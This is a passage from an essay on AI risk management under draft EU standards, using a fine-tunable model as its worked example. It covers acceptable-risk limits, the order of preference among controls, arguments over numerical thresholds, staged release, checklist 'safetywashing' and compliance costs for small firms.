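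The calculation does not justify the €5,000 limit. The company would profit from the model, while the people who lose money never agreed to the limit. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this the hardest step because it combines moral and technical judgement. In their view, neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral judgement alone, and the company should investigate what society as a whole finds acceptable. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could help by specifying to whom a risk must be acceptable, who should be on the team that judges it, and when to consult the people affected.

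prEN 18228, the unfinished European standard on risk management, leaves the limit to the provider. It requires objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", as the preview from iTeh Standards shows. The draft does not cover a company that only develops a model, but the company in the example could follow the same approach.

The draft uses separate processes to set criteria for individual risks and for the overall remaining risk. This is sensible because small risks add up. If the model had twelve risks with expected losses of €4,000 a year each, every one would pass the €5,000 test, but their combined expected loss would be €48,000 a year. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which a company can't sensibly express in euros.

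### The order of controls

prEN 18228 also has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control", an order of preference among measures. It presumably resembles the usual order in product safety, which Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe. Manufacturers make the design itself safe, for example by rounding the edges of a surgical instrument. They then add protective measures, such as guards or encryption, and finally give users information, such as a warning label.

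For the fine-tunable model, removing dangerous material from the training data would be a design measure. Filters and identity checks would be protective measures, and a notice that fine-tuning can weaken safety training would be information. The notice could help an honest customer building a pharmacy chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a criminal.

The order makes sense because a safe design does not depend on users following instructions. But the order is less reliable for AI than for surgical instruments, because a customer may be able to undo a model's safety training in an afternoon, whereas an instrument's rounded edge stays round. A provider should therefore check whether a design measure survives fine-tuning before preferring it to a filter.

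### Arguments for and against numerical limits

A published limit for AI, like the one for lead in food, would spare a small company its hardest judgement and make it difficult for managers to change the criteria when a launch is late.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes a more basic argument for quantifying risk. Without measuring the risk, nobody can tell how much risk-management measures reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Partly for such reasons, the nuclear and aviation industries gradually moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment. AI companies' safety frameworks, by contrast, typically have no explicit quantitative limits on risk. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, add that a standard based on thresholds lets companies choose the cheapest or most inventive way to meet them.

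One argument against numerical limits is that a risk estimate covers only the scenarios someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with frontier AI, people cannot even list all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them. It proposes repeatedly inventing plausible catastrophes and estimating the probability and losses of each. This would improve the estimate, but it would still omit any scenario nobody had imagined.

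Testing a model is also harder than testing for lead. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour among the features that make AI difficult to standardise. If the company sends the model 300 test requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what real users do.

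The third objection is about authority. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standards writers are reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority to interpret the law. Consumer and digital-rights groups agree that such decisions should be made through the democratic process.

These objections are strong against a single limit for all the risks of a general-purpose model, but weaker against limits for particular uses. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, for example, that the European Commission could require further investigation when a system for evaluating workers consistently gives protected groups scores that differ by 20%, and could set a much lower threshold for access to medical services. Companies could then test their systems against thresholds that a public authority had chosen.

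### Releasing and monitoring the model

The company could start by offering fine-tuning only on its own servers, to a small number of customers. It could then update the filters, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model. It should publish the weights later only if it found little misuse and the model would be acceptable without the filters. In the example, the expected loss without the filters would be at least €100,000, so the weights should stay private.

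The company might object that criminals can already use other models. This argument concerns *marginal risk*, the amount that one release adds to the risk from existing technology. It is a fair point, since some of the scams would happen anyway. But the 2026 report warns that small increases can add up. If five releases in a row each raise the total risk by 10%, the total rises by 61%, even though each company can truthfully say that it added little.

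After release, the company can compare its estimate with what happens. It expects about one successful scam a year with identity checks in place and filters that always fail together. If banks trace ten scams to its model in a year, at least one of its assumptions is wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends a review when observed harm differs from predicted harm. A lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety, because most victims can't tell which model wrote the message.

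The catalogue also suggests watching for uses that nobody planned and encouraging customers to report serious problems. The company should use what it learns to make new estimates and perhaps adopt new measures.

### Whether checklists invite box-ticking

A company can tick 109 boxes without making its model any safer. Gipiškis and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for giving an impression of safety in place of real risk management. They think commercial pressure makes it tempting. A red-teaming exercise can take hundreds of hours, delay a launch and keep staff from improving the product. A completed checklist takes much less work and may look just as good to a customer.

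Their reply, that checklists make oversights less likely, is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. Evidence from surgery is mixed. When eight hospitals in different countries introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when about a hundred hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists, deaths and complications hardly changed. Neither comparison was a randomised experiment, so other changes may have affected the results. One plausible explanation for the difference is that some hospitals formally adopted the checklist but did not use it consistently during operations.

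The surgical checklist is only loosely comparable to a catalogue of AI risks. It has 19 short items, such as confirming the patient's identity, which a team can complete in minutes. A catalogue entry about fine-tuning describes a problem, and someone still has to decide what to do about it.

Companies could make it harder to treat a catalogue as a box-ticking exercise by recording evidence for each relevant entry. For the fine-tuning entry, a company could fine-tune its model on three typical customer datasets and record how often each version refuses harmful requests, compared with the original. It could also name the person who decided that the result was good enough. Unlike a ticked box, this record would let an auditor repeat the test.

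### The burden on small firms

This work takes staff that a small company may not have. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Providers of high-risk systems expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of their founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000–300,000 a year.

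Most of the companies thought complying with a single standard typically takes 12 months. *Making digital regulation work*, an OECD.AI article about the same study, gives 6–12 months. JTC 21 was working on about 35 standards at the time. Healthcare companies that already followed medical-device rules were more confident than companies new to regulation.

These figures are rough, because the companies were mostly predicting the cost of standards that did not exist yet, and they had a reason to emphasise that cost. The authors have interests too. Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Linda Jäck works for an institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. The study also concerns high-risk systems more than general-purpose models. But it is hard to dispute the complaint that small firms have fewer people to share the work.

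A free catalogue reduces only a small part of this cost. A longer list of risks would not have solved one manufacturing firm's problem. The firm told Kilian and colleagues that it could document how it developed its AI but didn't know which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable.

Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that a public institution could host tests and the computing infrastructure to run them, free of charge. For the company in the example, a shared test of how fine-tuning affects safety training would probably save more work than a hundred more catalogue entries. If small providers are exempted from costly measures, the exemption should depend on the model as well as the company's size, because a firm with ten employees can publish weights that millions of people download.
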